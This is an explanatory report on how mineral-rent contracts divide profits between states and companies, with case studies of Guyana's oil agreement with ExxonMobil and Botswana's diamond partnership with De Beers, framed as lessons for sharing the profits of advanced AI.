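# What Joint Ventures over Mineral Wealth Suggest for Sharing the Profits of Advanced AI

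## Mineral rents, the contracts that divide them, and the question for AI

In most countries the state owns the oil, gas and metals in the ground, while private companies hold much of the capital and skill needed to extract them. A contract between the two settles who pays for the work, who loses if it fails and who keeps the money if it succeeds. Governments have been signing such contracts for about a century, with very uneven results. Some of the money has gone to schools or to a yearly dividend for every resident. Some of it disappeared, and some never reached the state because an early government had agreed to poor terms.

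Advanced artificial intelligence may pose the same problem of division if a few firms come to earn profits on the scale of a national oil boom. What do past booms teach about sharing such profits? Plans for sharing them already exist, including the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by an AI firm to give away a rising share of extremely large profits. These plans are mostly untried, whereas mineral contracts have divided very large sums for decades, under good and bad governments. Most of the evidence comes from six cases: diamonds in Botswana; oil in Norway, Alaska and Chad; copper and cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo; and a copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea. An important difference is that a state usually owns its oil before it begins to bargain, while no public body has a comparable title to AI.

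### Rent, and why a state can tax it heavily

Economists define rent as income above all costs of production, including a normal return on capital. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80. Running the wells costs $15 a barrel, and paying back the money spent on exploration and platforms takes another $15. Investors also want $10, the amount their capital would have earned elsewhere at similar risk. The project is therefore worth doing at $40 a barrel, and the other $40 is rent.

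If the rent is $40 a barrel, a state that takes three quarters of it collects $30. The company still covers its costs, earns its normal return and keeps the other $10, so it drills the same wells. It can't move the oilfield to escape the tax, as a factory owner might move a factory. Elena Chirkova's survey of the field for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (2017), describes oil as the easiest industry to tax and one that yields unusually large rents.

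The form of the tax matters as much as its size. A royalty is a share of the value or volume extracted, due whether or not there is a profit. If oil from a second field costs $70 a barrel to produce, including a normal return, and sells for $80, a 20% royalty takes $16 and leaves the company $6 short. The oil stays in the ground, although each barrel would have yielded $10 of rent. A tax on rent alone would have left the field worth producing. But a royalty is easier to collect, because an official needs to know only the number of barrels and the price. To tax rent, the official also has to know the company's costs, and the company keeps those records itself.

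Rent is also easy to overestimate after a discovery. If each exploration well costs $100 million and one in five finds oil, the successful well must earn $500 million, plus a return, for the company to break even on all five. A finance minister who looks only at the successful well will count $400 million of that as rent. Taxing away that $400 million would not harm the existing field, but it would stop anybody from drilling the next five wells.

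### Who carries the risk and who sees the books

The oldest arrangement is the concession. The company receives the right to explore and produce in an area, owns what it extracts, and pays the state a royalty and income tax, sometimes with an extra tax on high profits. It bears the risk of dry wells and cost overruns. The state collects its royalty even in bad years, but its tax revenue rises and falls with the mineral's price. The company holds most of the information, and the state has to obtain it through audits.

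Under a production-sharing agreement, the state keeps ownership of the oil and hires the company as a contractor. The company puts up the money, recovers its costs from the oil produced ("cost oil"), and splits the rest ("profit oil") with the state. If it finds nothing, it loses its money. The state and the company then argue over accounting rather than tax law, because with an even split, every extra dollar of cost the company claims takes 50 cents from the state.

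In a joint venture, the state and a private firm own a company together and share its profits and board seats. The state receives dividends on top of any royalty and tax, and its directors can see the company's accounts. In return, it takes on an owner's risks. It may have to put up its part of the capital or borrow it against future dividends, and it earns nothing from its shares in years when the company pays no dividend. A minority stake may give the state information but not control, since the private partner can still move profit out through management fees or by selling the mineral cheaply to an affiliate. The state also has to regulate a company it partly owns.

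Of these contracts, the service contract gives the state the largest share, since the state keeps all the oil and pays the company a fee, either for work done or for each barrel produced. The state takes the whole gain from a high price and the whole loss from a low one. The contractor's risk depends on whether the fee is due when the wells fail. This form also requires the most from the government, which needs a national company able to plan the work and judge whether the contractor is doing it well.

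Actual agreements mix these elements, and the label on the cover is a poor guide to how much the state receives.

### Guyana's agreement with ExxonMobil, in barrels

Guyana, a South American country of about a million people, has a production-sharing agreement with a royalty added. ExxonMobil discovered oil off Guyana's coast in 2015, in the Stabroek Block, and signed the present contract in 2016. The state holds no stake in the venture. ExxonMobil operates the block with a 45% interest, while Chevron holds 30% and the Chinese company CNOOC holds 25%, according to a Reuters report in Offshore Engineer, *ExxonMobil Offshore Oil Venture in Guyana Recoups Initial Costs* (2026).

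The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international body that promotes disclosure of such contracts, lists the main terms in *Contract transparency next steps for Guyana*: a 2% royalty on gross sales, a 75% ceiling on cost recovery, an even split of the rest, and various tax exemptions. If a month's production is 100 barrels and the companies' outstanding costs exceed the ceiling, they keep 75 barrels for costs. They and the state each take 12.5 of the remaining 25, and the companies owe the state a royalty worth 2 barrels. Guyana ends with 14.5 barrels and the companies with 85.5. IEEFA, an energy finance research institute and persistent critic of the deal, focused its criticism on this split. Costs above the ceiling carry forward to later months, as Stabroek News explained in *The 'fiscal terms' of Guyana's 2016, Production Sharing Agreement* (2018), so the companies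 can claim the full 75% for years.

The cap on cost recovery stopped binding in the summer of 2026. ExxonMobil's chief financial officer, Neil Hansen, said on 31 July that the group had recovered the $55 billion it had invested since 2014, about two years early. From then on, the group recovered only running costs and new spending from production. The sharing formula had not changed, but President Irfaan Ali said in August that costs now took about 20 barrels in every 100, and that Guyana and the group each received 39.8 (Kaieteur News, *Guyana's profits move from 12.5% to 39.8%*, 2026).

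| Out of 100 barrels | While the ceiling binds | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost oil, to the companies | 75 | 20.4 |
| Profit oil, to the state | 12.5 | 39.8 |
| Profit oil, to the companies | 12.5 | 39.8 |
| Royalty, from the companies to the state | 2 | 2 |
| State's total | 14.5 | 41.8 |

The 14.5% is Guyana's share of revenue, though critics often quote it as a share of profit. The usual measure of a state's share is government take, the percentage of a project's surplus (revenue minus costs) that the state receives through royalties, taxes and dividends combined. If costs are counted as the companies recover them, 25 of every 100 barrels were left over before July 2026, and the state took 14.5 of them, or 58%. Since then it has taken 41.8 of 79.6, or about 53%. Guyana therefore receives a little more than half of the surplus, provided that the claimed costs are genuine. The ceiling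 mainly delayed Guyana's income by years, which reduced its value. IEEFA had also forecast that by 2027 the country would carry a hidden liability to the companies of more than $34 billion, counting development costs, decommissioning and tax concessions, but ExxonMobil's early recovery of its outlay removed much of the basis for that forecast.

It is debatable whether slightly more than half was a good deal for the state. Repsol, Tullow and Eco (Atlantic) accepted less favourable terms in the same country, with a state share of profit oil that rises with output to as much as 60%, though Anadarko, like ExxonMobil, got an even split (Stabroek News, 2018). ExxonMobil argued that critics pick out single terms and overlook a total return that transforms an economy whose annual national budget was around $4 billion (Kaieteur News, 2023). Generous terms are usually justified by the risk that the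 company will find nothing, but that argument is weaker here because the discovery came a year before the contract. On the other hand, the government was not negotiating from scratch, because an older agreement already covered the block, and the 2016 contract raised the royalty from 1% to 2% (Kaieteur News, 2017).

The state's oil income is now large by Guyanese standards. In the first half of 2026, with the ceiling still in force, the state received about $2 billion from a field that made $12 billion (Martinez, *Guyana Banked $2bn of Oil Money in Six Months*, 2026). The third quarter brought another $1.886 billion, raising the total to $3.88 billion by the end of September, against a government forecast of $2.8 billion for the whole year (Kaieteur News, *Guyana's oil earnings hit US$3.88B, surpass 2026 projection*, 2026). October added a record $1.26 billion (The Rio Times, *Guyana Oil Fund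 Takes Record US$1.26B Month*, 2026). Four projects pump about 900,000 barrels a day, and a fifth should add 250,000.

### The quarrel over the next project

The current dispute is about costs the companies have not yet incurred. Stabroek is one contract area with many projects, and the companies may recover the cost of a new project from the oil of older ones. A ring-fence would make each project repay its costs from its own output. Without one, each dollar spent on a new project immediately removes a dollar of profit oil, which costs the state 50 cents. Guyana gets that money back later if the project succeeds and loses it if the project fails, so in effect it finances half of an investment it does not control. *Govt. not keen on ring-fencing 8th project if approved* (Kaieteur News, 2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund urged Guyana to ring-fence in reports of 2017, 2018 and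 2019, and warns that another project could push the state's share from 39.8% back to 12.5%.

Four days after that article, ExxonMobil announced that the government had approved the eighth project, Longtail, a $12.5 billion gas and condensate development due to start up in 2030 (*ExxonMobil Advances Next Phase Of Guyana Development With Longtail*, Oil and Gas Online, 2026). The natural resources ministry denied that Longtail would return the share to 12.5% (*Guyana Denies Oil Share Fell Back to 12.5%*, Santos, 2026).

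A rough calculation supports the ministry's position if Longtail is considered alone. Spread over four years, the project costs about $3 billion a year, or about 13% of the oil sold if sales continue at the pace of early 2026. The state's profit share would then drop from 40% to about 33%. But if the oil price halved, the same spending and running costs would take two thirds of output and leave the state with about 17%. A fall to 12.5% would require a slump in prices or several large projects at once, and ExxonMobil is already pursuing a ninth project.

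Officials say they cannot add a ring-fence without renegotiating the contract, and that they will not renegotiate. Their main reason is Article 32, a stabilisation clause, which shields an investor from later changes in tax or law. Under the wording quoted in Kaieteur News (2021), the government "shall not amend, modify, rescind, terminate, declare invalid or unenforceable" the agreement, or require its renegotiation, except where the agreement expressly allows it. According to the Guyana Chronicle's *Why does Guyana honour the Stabroek Block petroleum agreement?*, new petroleum taxes need the companies' consent. Parliament can still change the law, but if a change harms the companies, the government must compensate them for their losses, a provision that the accountant and lawyer Christopher Ram singled out for criticism in Kaieteur News (2018).

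The clause may constrain the government less than ministers suggest. Kaieteur News pointed out to its government source that the state had introduced a flaring fee and, in 2021, a sweeping local content law, neither of which appears in the 2016 text. The government also had to approve Longtail before the companies could build it, which gave it bargaining power. The Rio Times' *Guyana Denies Exxon Advised on Cost Limit* (2026) reports that the government says it never discussed ring-fencing the project with ExxonMobil.

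### The obsolescing bargain

Companies ask for clauses like Article 32 because they expect governments to change their minds. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain, in which bargaining power shifts from the investor to the state once the investor's money is sunk.

The company has the stronger bargaining position at the beginning. Nobody knows how much oil there is, the government lacks the capital to find out, and the company can take its rigs to another country, so it gets generous terms. Then it spends billions on wells, platforms and pipelines that have almost no use anywhere else. Once oil flows, the risk that justified the terms has gone, officials have learned what the field costs to run, and voters see a foreign company making a lot of money.

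Before investing, the company needed to be sure of $40 from each $80 barrel. After investing, it will keep pumping for anything above the $15 it costs to run the wells, because stopping would not bring back the money already spent. The state can therefore take up to $65 a barrel without losing production. Of that, $40 is rent, and the other $25 is the repayment and normal return that persuaded the company to invest. The state often raises taxes, demands shares or takes over the field after the price jumps or a new government takes office.

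Companies anticipate this and protect themselves with stabilisation clauses, arbitration outside the country and contracts that repay their costs first, or they demand a higher return for the risk. A government that cannot make a believable promise therefore gets worse terms at the start. Later, a government holds back mostly because it wants further investment and needs the company's skills.

Guyana fits the first half of this story better than the second. The party that came to power after 2016 dislikes the deal. Natural resources minister Vickram Bharrat called it "one of the worst ever between a government and an oil company" but promised to respect it, according to Argus Media's *Guyana seeks bigger take from new oil contracts*. The government has sought better terms in new contracts and left the old one unchanged. Because new projects keep coming in the same block, it still wants the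 companies to invest, and the bargain has been slow to obsolesce.

### Two dangers for the country that receives the money

A large government take does not guarantee that citizens end up better off. The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen growth, government or peace. Chirkova traces the term to a 1993 book on mineral economies by the British economist Richard Auty. Pouokam (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Sharing Resource Wealth Inclusively Within and Across Generations*, sets out the main mechanisms that could produce such an effect. A boom raises wages and the real exchange rate, which makes farms and factories less able to compete abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas from the 1960s. Talented people pursue a share of the rent when they might have built businesses. Governments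 feel secure and neglect education or put off reforms. Armed groups fight over the deposit. Public revenue also swings with the commodity price, so spending begun in a boom becomes unaffordable in a slump. The report considers how well the statistics support the claim after presenting the six cases.

A rentier state lives mainly on rents and so depends little on taxing its citizens. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in 1970 to describe Iran under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. A government that needs taxes has to persuade people to pay them, and taxpayers tend to ask how their money was spent. The worry is that a government funded by oil can avoid both and use the money to buy political support. Chirkova lists the usual means as public jobs, inflated salaries and pensions, and cheap fuel and electricity. She cites a World Bank estimate that up to 80% of citizens in the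 Gulf states worked in the public sector during the 1990s. Such spending does share the rent to some extent, but people receive it as a favour from their rulers and have little means of checking how much there was to begin with.

### Three tests for every case

The first of three tests applied to each of the six arrangements is how much of the rent the public captured. Government take is the nearest usable measure, since calculating the rent exactly would require knowing what return the investors needed. It does not show where the money went after it reached the treasury, so a country can have a high government take and still have poor schools and clinics.

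The company's costs need checking as much as the government's spending does, and auditors, legislators, journalists or a court may be able to do it. Guyana's record is mixed. It publishes the receipts of its Natural Resource Fund, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) fed by oil revenue, in the official gazette. But Guyanese learned from ExxonMobil's call with its shareholders that the $55 billion had been paid off, and their president took almost three weeks to address it. Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026) reports that the fund received $2.5 billion in 2025 and the government withdrew $2.4 billion, which left little of that year's money for saving.

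The third question is whether the terms survived a change of power or price. A sharing arrangement is worth little to citizens if the next president can empty the fund, or if the company can abandon it when prices fall. The answer has to be read alongside the other two, because a bad contract with a strong stabilisation clause can outlast several governments.

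## Botswana's diamond partnership with De Beers

At independence in 1966, Botswana had 12 kilometres of tarred road and 22 citizens with a university degree. Output per head rose from about $90 a year then to about $9,500 in 2011, close to Malaysia's. Diamonds paid for much of the change, and the state has mined nearly all of them in partnership with De Beers. *Export Restrictions on Raw Materials* (Korinek, 2013), written for the OECD, describes the arrangement in detail and treats it as a model for other countries. Keith Jefferis, a former deputy governor of Botswana's central bank, contributed the chapter on public revenue. Ten years after the paper was published, the market for natural diamonds collapsed, and so did the country's finances.

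### From tribal rights to half the company

Under British rule, tribes owned the mineral rights in much of the country. The Mines and Minerals Act of 1967 transferred these rights to the new state. In the same year, De Beers' geologists found a diamond deposit at Orapa, on Bangwato land. The first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to the Bangwato chieftaincy. His own people therefore gave up the most, which made the transfer easier for other tribes to accept. The transfer also meant that De Beers dealt with a single owner and that no district had a mine of its own to fight over.

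Botswana was in a weak position when it first bargained with De Beers. It had almost no money or engineers, and nobody in the government knew what rough diamonds were worth. When the two sides set up a company in 1969 to mine Orapa, the government received 15% of it. Production began in 1971.

De Beers then found a smaller deposit at Letlhakane, for which it wanted licences, and in 1973 it discovered Jwaneng, which became the most profitable diamond mine in the world. The government used the new licences to renegotiate ownership of the whole company, now called Debswana, and raised its stake to 50% in 1975.

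This looks like the obsolescing bargain, since De Beers had already sunk its money at Orapa, but the government had new deposits to offer and didn't seize anything. De Beers had a strong reason to want those deposits. Until the end of the 1980s, the company controlled about 90% of the world's sales of rough diamonds and kept prices steady by limiting how many stones reached the market. A rival with a mine as rich as Jwaneng could have ended that control.

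Botswana's next gain came from a slump in the early 1980s, when diamond prices were low and Debswana stockpiled stones instead of selling them. The market recovered in 1986 and De Beers bought the stockpile, paying partly in cash and partly in its own shares, which came with the right to appoint two directors to its main board. The stockpile was so large that it could have depressed prices if anyone else had sold it, so Debswana was in a good position to ask for more than cash. Botswana now owns 15% of De Beers, and the mining group Anglo American owns the other 85%.

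### Moving the sales to Gaborone

In the 2000s the government began to seek jobs as well as revenue from its diamonds. Debswana's original mining licences came up for renewal in 2004, and according to Korinek, the government used the renewal to raise its overall share of the revenue and to bring the sorting and valuing of its stones into the country. When De Beers' contract to sell Debswana's output was due for renewal in 2006, the government obtained a promise that some of the diamonds would go to firms that cut and polished them in Botswana. By 2012 there were 21 such firms employing about 3,500 people, a useful addition to the 12,000 whom the mines employed directly, although cutting adds little to a diamond's value compared with mining or retail.

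The September 2011 contract went further. De Beers agreed to move its entire rough-diamond sales operation from London to Gaborone, the capital, including the sale of stones from Canada, Namibia and South Africa. It also agreed that a new state company, the Okavango Diamond Company, could auction up to 12% of Debswana's output at first, rising to 15% by 2016. In exchange, De Beers received a ten-year sales contract, twice the usual length. Botswana could ask for these concessions because its mines supplied about 70% of De Beers' production by value, and De Beers had no comparable source elsewhere.

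Talks over the next contract lasted years. President Mokgweetsi Masisi publicly threatened to walk away, and in 2023 the two sides signed an outline but not the final, binding agreements. Masisi's party lost power in the late 2024 election, for the first time since independence. The new president, Duma Boko, signed a version of the deal in February 2025. Okavango's share, by then 25%, rises to 30% of Debswana's output for five years and 40% for the next five, and could reach 50% if the parties extend the contract for five more. Debswana's mining licences now run to 2054 instead of 2029.

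Both sides needed an agreement by then. Boko's government was short of cash. Anglo American had put its share of De Beers up for sale in May 2024, and a buyer would have paid little for a diamond company with an uncertain claim on its main mines. The terms had survived a change of ruling party, but at a time when neither side could easily abandon them.

### How half the shares produce about 80% of the profit

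Korinek puts the government's share of Debswana's revenue minus costs at between 80% and 82%, though the government owns only half the company. In 2013 diamond mines paid the state a royalty of 10% of the value of their stones, and mining companies then paid a profit tax at a rate that rose with profitability. The two owners split what was left equally, and the state withheld 7.5% of dividends as tax.

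The profit tax rate, in per cent, is 70 − 1,500/x, where x is taxable profit as a percentage of gross income. The rate is 40% when x is 50 and 50% when x is 75. It can't fall below the ordinary company tax rate, then 22%, and would reach 55% only for a mine with no costs. The tax due under this formula equals 70% of profit minus 15% of sales. It captures rent well because, above the minimum rate, the state takes 70 cents of every extra dollar of profit that comes from lower costs.

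Suppose Debswana sells $100 of diamonds and spends $30 on running its mines and on new equipment, leaving a surplus of $70. After a $10 royalty, the taxable profit is $60. That is 60% of sales, so the tax rate is 45% and the tax is $27. The remaining $33 goes out as dividends.

| Out of $100 of sales | State | De Beers |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty, 10% of sales | $10.00 | |
| Profit tax, 45% of $60 | $27.00 | |
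| Dividends, half of $33 each | $16.50 | $16.50 |
| Withholding tax on De Beers' dividend | $1.24 | −$1.24 |
| Total | $54.74 | $15.26 |
| Share of the $70 surplus | 78% | 22% |

Most of the state's money from the partnership comes from taxes. With the same taxes but no shares, it would still receive 56% of the surplus. Its 50% stake adds 22 percentage points, which is substantial but less than the phrase "50-50 partnership" suggests.

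The result is slightly below 80%, and the published terms still give the state only 77% to 79% if costs are anywhere between $20 and $40. Botswana's stake in De Beers might explain the difference. If De Beers passed all of its $15.26 to its shareholders, Botswana would receive another $2.29, and its share would be 81.5%. Over the same range of costs, its share would be 80% to 82%, which matches Korinek's range. The match may be a coincidence, because she says the money comes from tax and the joint venture's profits, and does not mention dividends from De Beers itself.

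The other possibility is that Debswana pays different rates. Botswana's law fixes the royalty and tax terms for every mineral except diamonds. Diamond companies negotiate theirs, and Debswana's agreement is confidential. Korinek states the 80% to 82% figure as fact in her summary, but later writes only that it "is believed". Industry executives told her that diamond companies in practice pay tax at rates similar to those for other minerals. The published formula therefore seems to be a fair guide to Debswana's terms, but citizens of Botswana can't check it against the agreement.

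### What the board and the auctions can detect

De Beers owns half of Debswana, the company that mines the diamonds, and also buys most of its stones, so it can gain from a low price. Suppose its trading arm pays Debswana $90 for a stone worth $100. Under the published terms, the state loses $1 of royalty, $4.80 of profit tax, $2.10 of dividends and about 16 cents of withholding tax, or $8.06 in total. De Beers loses $1.94 of dividends but gains $10 when it resells the stone, for a net gain of $8.06 before tax on its trading profit. The state's 15% stake in De Beers would return at most $1.21 of that.

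This can happen without fraud. Oil has a published price, but every diamond is different, and two experts will value the same stone differently. For years Debswana also had to sell everything to De Beers, which had no obligation to buy. When demand collapsed in 2009, Debswana stopped mining for several months, sent thousands of workers home on full pay and cut 580 jobs.

Board seats let the state see both sides of the sale. The government and De Beers each appoint six of Debswana's directors, and the managing director also sits on the board. In 2013 the government's directors included the governor of the central bank, the attorney general and the senior officials of the mining and finance ministries. The government's two directors on the De Beers board could also see how the group priced and sold the stones it bought. Korinek thinks the seats taught officials how the industry worked and made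 them better negotiators. The seats also helped with costs, which matter to the state because it bears about 86 cents of each extra dollar that Debswana spends. The drawback is that the senior official in the ministry that regulates mining was also a director of the country's largest mine operator.

A director can't tell from a price alone whether another buyer would have paid more, but Okavango's auctions provide evidence. Buyers submit sealed bids, and officials can compare the results with what De Beers pays for similar stones. Korinek cites research by Cramton, Dinkin and Wilson (2012), which found that the mining company BHP Billiton and others had obtained higher prices since 2010, generally through auctions. But those sellers had a small share of the market, and their prices were more volatile. De Beers' regular customers also pay for a reliable supply of particular stones, which a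 single auction can't offer. The comparison works best if Okavango receives the same mix of stones as De Beers, and Okavango's growing share of output makes it harder for either side to dismiss the auction price as unrepresentative.

### Spending the money on schools and roads

From the start, Botswana's governments treated diamond income as the proceeds of selling an asset, to be spent only on other assets. Since 1994 officials have tracked this with the Sustainable Budget Index, which divides non-investment spending by non-mineral revenue. If the index is 1 or below, non-mineral revenue covers the government's running costs and the diamond money can be invested or saved, while an index above 1 means the government is using diamond money to pay some of those costs.

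According to Korinek, the government received 347 billion pula in mineral revenue from 1983/84 to 2012/13 and invested 366 billion (all amounts are in 2010 prices). About 42% of the investment went to education, 14% to health, and 44% to other projects, the largest of which were electricity and water, housing, and roads. Non-investment spending was 315 billion pula and ordinary revenue was 380 billion, so the index for the whole period was about 0.83, though it rose above 1 between 2001 and 2005.

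Education and access to clean water improved substantially as a result. Fewer than one person in a thousand had finished secondary school at independence, but by the 2000s almost every child attended junior secondary school. Adult literacy passed 85%, and about 95% of people had clean water by 2004.

The index is lenient because it counts teachers' and nurses' salaries as investment. If all spending on education and health counted as running costs, the thirty-year figure would be 1.37 instead of 0.83. The higher figure overstates the problem, since part of the money built schools and hospitals, but the government has to pay the salaries every year whether or not diamonds sell. Defence accounted for 12% of the other investment. No law requires the government to keep the index below 1, and the national development plan in force when Korinek wrote didn't mention it.

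The six-year plan did impose some discipline, because the government could spend public money only on projects that were in the plan and that Parliament had approved. Officials gathered proposals partly through the *kgotla*, the public assembly in which Tswana chiefs traditionally heard their people's views. Korinek found that projects had been chosen largely on technical merit, although money outside the plan was growing.

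Diamond money that the government didn't spend went into savings. The Pula Fund is the long-term part of the country's foreign reserves. The central bank sets aside enough foreign currency to pay for imports and other short-term needs and puts the rest in the fund, which invests it abroad, mostly in bonds. Keeping the money abroad limits the rise in the exchange rate that hurts other exporters. But no rule sets how much must go into the fund or how much may come out, so it grew when there was money left over. Norway, by contrast, limits what its government may spend from its oil fund each year.

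Botswana ran a budget surplus every year for fifteen years up to 1997, and the government's savings minus its debts reached 88% of GDP in the late 1990s. It then spent part of those savings on a new pension scheme for its employees and ran deficits in eight of the next fifteen years. The diamond revenue had gone into schools, roads and pensions, and by December 2012 the government's debts exceeded its savings by 1.5 billion pula.

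### Secrecy, inequality and the San

Foreign investors and anti-corruption organisations have long rated Botswana well, and in 2012 Transparency International ranked it level with Spain. It scores much worse on disclosure. The government has not published its agreements with De Beers. When Korinek wrote, it had also declined to join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, although De Beers was a member. A 2011 assessment found that the Pula Fund complied with only 15% of the international principles for such funds, and the fund didn't name its outside managers or report their results. Ministers argued that commercial secrecy protected the country's position in a secretive industry. The secrecy also left voters to rely on officials' word about the country's most important contract.

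The Botswana Democratic Party governed from 1966 to 2024. It won regular elections against legal opponents, and courts and newspapers operated freely by the region's standards. But throughout that time the same party negotiated with De Beers, appointed the directors who were supposed to watch it, and decided where the money went. In 2005 the government expelled the political scientist Kenneth Good, an outspoken critic.

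Growth did not spread income evenly. The World Bank's most recent household figures, from 2015/16, give Botswana a Gini coefficient of about 0.53, among the highest in the world. A coefficient of 0 means equal incomes, and 1 means one person has all the income. Diamond mines employ few people and pay them well. Mining wages in 2011 were more than twice the national average. Everyone else depended on how the government used the revenue. Unemployment was 27.6% in early 2024, and 38.2% among young people.

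The San, hunter-gatherers who had lived in the Kalahari long before the Tswana arrived, have the most serious complaint. In 1997 and 2002 the government moved most of them out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve and shut off services to those who stayed. It said it was protecting wildlife and bringing people closer to schools and clinics. Many San and their supporters abroad believed it wanted the land for diamonds, which the government denied. In 2006 the High Court ruled the state had deprived the San of their land unlawfully. A British company, Gem Diamonds, later opened a mine inside the reserve, though that doesn't prove diamonds were the motive for the removals. The 1967 law had given all minerals to the state, which left the San, a small and politically weak people, with no rights over minerals under their land and no share of their own in what the state might earn from them.

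### The slump

Demand for natural diamonds fell sharply in 2023 and 2024. Chinese buyers spent less, and American couples increasingly bought laboratory-grown stones, which are chemically and physically identical to natural ones. A one-carat natural diamond cost about $4,220 in shops and a laboratory-grown one about $800, according to the International Monetary Fund's annual review, *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025).

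Botswana mined 25.1 million carats in 2023 and 17.9 million in 2024, and the IMF expected 14.8 million in 2025. The government's mineral revenue fell from 13.3% of GDP in the financial year 2022/23 to 1.9% in 2024/25. The tax terms made the fall steeper because they give the state most of the profit, which shrinks faster than sales when prices drop. If the price in the earlier example halved and costs stayed at $30, Debswana's sales would fall from $100 to $50, but the state's income would fall from about $55 to about $15.

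Botswana's economy shrank by 2.8% in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025, according to World Bank figures cited in *Botswana: Duma Boko Doubles Down On Diamonds* (Fabricius, 2026). The budget deficit was 7.1% of GDP in 2024/25, and the government began to pay suppliers late. Between 2023 and 2025, public debt rose from about 22% of GDP to just under the legal ceiling of 40%.

The slump only partly explains how quickly the money ran out. In 2001 the government's savings exceeded its debts by 71% of GDP. It spent those savings over the next two decades, partly to get through the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and partly because it did not cut spending as mineral revenue gradually declined. The Fund had warned for years that the Sustainable Budget Index measured the wrong thing. The index records whether diamond money went into investment, while the Fund wanted to know how much the government could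 afford to spend if the diamonds ran out. In 2024/25 the government's primary deficit (before interest) was 18.5% of GDP, excluding mineral revenue and its share of regional customs revenue.

The situation has since improved somewhat. Finance minister Ndaba Gaolathe now expects a deficit of 3.1% of GDP for the year to March 2027, according to Reuters' *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (2026). He attributed the improvement to spending controls and unexpected income from the central bank, neither of which has much to do with a recovery in diamonds. *IMF urges Botswana to rein in public spending* (Monnaatlala, 2026) reported at the end of November that the IMF expects growth of 3% in 2026 but considers that too slow to solve the country's problems.

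### The plan to own 30% of De Beers

On 9 November 2026 President Boko told Parliament that Botswana would double its stake in De Beers to 30%. He also endorsed the Global Diamond Consortium, a group led by De Beers' former chief executive Gareth Penny, as the buyer of Anglo American's holding. Botswana's approval matters because it has a right of first refusal over Anglo's shares, which lets it buy them before an outsider can. In July it was still deciding whether to use that right alone or with partners, according to Reuters' *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026).

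Anglo was discussing a sale of De Beers for about $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026). *De Beers Set to Sell for US$1 Billion* (Ncube, 2026) puts the company's value in 2011 at $12.75 billion. Nobody has published the price Botswana would pay. If $1 billion buys Anglo's 85%, another 15% would cost about $175 million. Angola, which plans to join the purchase, expects to pay about $180 million for 10%, according to Bizcommunity's *$180m for a slice of Anglo American's De Beers stake*. At that price, Botswana's 15% would cost $270 million. Either sum is around 1% of Botswana's GDP.

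Later costs may be larger. *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026) reported that rough diamond prices fell another 32% in the first half of 2026 and that De Beers lost $113 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Jefferis told Fabricius that the new owners would have to pay for investment at several mines, for restructuring and for any further losses. He called the belief that De Beers will recover once Anglo has gone "clearly a risky assumption", though he acknowledged confidence in Penny and his partners.

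A year before the announcement, IMF staff had advised the government not to increase its stake, because its finances were weak and it already depended too much on diamonds. This argument is strong because Botswana's tax revenue, its Debswana dividends and much of its foreign currency already rise and fall with the price of rough diamonds. More De Beers shares will lose value in the same years that this income falls, when the government most needs something it can sell.

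Boko said that a larger stake would make Botswana De Beers' largest single shareholder and give it more influence over the company's strategy for decades. Botswana would also recover more of any profit that moves from the mines to the trading arm. With 30% of the shares, it would get back 30 cents of each dollar instead of 15. But the 2025 contract already protects Botswana against that loss by giving Okavango a larger portion of the stones, and Botswana can sell through Okavango's auctions without paying for De Beers' mines in South Africa.

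Thirty per cent would not give Botswana control either. An industry source asked Mckay why the consortium would accept less than half of the company, and nobody has explained how the shares will be divided. Boko said Namibia and Angola would take part, and Angola's mines ministry confirmed the country's plan to buy 10%, according to *Angola to buy 10% stake in De Beers* (Mishra, 2026). *Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers to 30%* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the consortium had not finalised its purchase when Boko spoke. Anglo said that day that it was still working towards binding documents, and a week later it was still preparing to sell.

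### Older institutions or a good contract

De Beers plays a small part in the best-known explanation of Botswana's success. In *An African Success Story: Botswana* (2003), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that the country had good institutions before it had diamonds. Tswana chiefs had to defend their decisions in the *kgotla*, where ordinary men could criticise them, and British rule was light enough to leave these habits mostly in place. The leaders at independence owned large cattle herds and wanted secure property rights for their own sake. The government was therefore used to limits on its power when the diamond money arrived. The economists also credited wise decisions by Khama and his successor, Quett Masire, and the diamonds themselves, which brought in so much money that no important group wanted to risk upsetting the arrangement.

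The 1967 law is the best evidence for this view. Chiefs peacefully gave up mineral rights to a government that was about a year old, and it is hard to see how a contract with De Beers could explain that. The contract also cannot explain why the government spent the money on schools, because De Beers paid the treasury and had no say in the budget.

Korinek puts more weight on the partnership. She suggests that a country with 22 graduates couldn't have audited a foreign mining company from outside, and that it found managing one close relationship easier than regulating many small firms. Its officials learned the business on the board and used that knowledge in the next negotiation. The timing of the government's demands fits this explanation. They became more technical with each contract, from a bigger stake in the 1970s to auctions and sorting rooms forty years later.

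Sierra Leone's government took 51% of the country's main diamond company in the early 1970s, a larger share than Botswana's, but this did not protect the diamonds from the country's rulers. President Siaka Stevens and his associates diverted much of the trade, and official exports had almost vanished by the late 1980s. Sierra Leone is only a rough comparison, because the geology also differed. Botswana's diamonds lie in deep pipes, where a company can fence the mine and count its output, while many of Sierra Leone's were in river gravel, where anyone with a shovel and a sieve could dig them up and smuggle them out.

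The *kgotla* is not a sufficient explanation either. Lesotho's people are closely related to the Tswana, and they had a similar tradition of public assemblies and were also under light British rule. Yet in 1970 Lesotho's prime minister cancelled an election he was losing. Lesotho had no mine like Jwaneng to pay for roads and schools while its politics settled down. Part of Botswana's good fortune also came from De Beers' control of the world market, which for decades protected it from the price swings that ruined other mineral exporters' budgets. By 2013 De Beers' share of rough-diamond sales had fallen from 90% to 36%.

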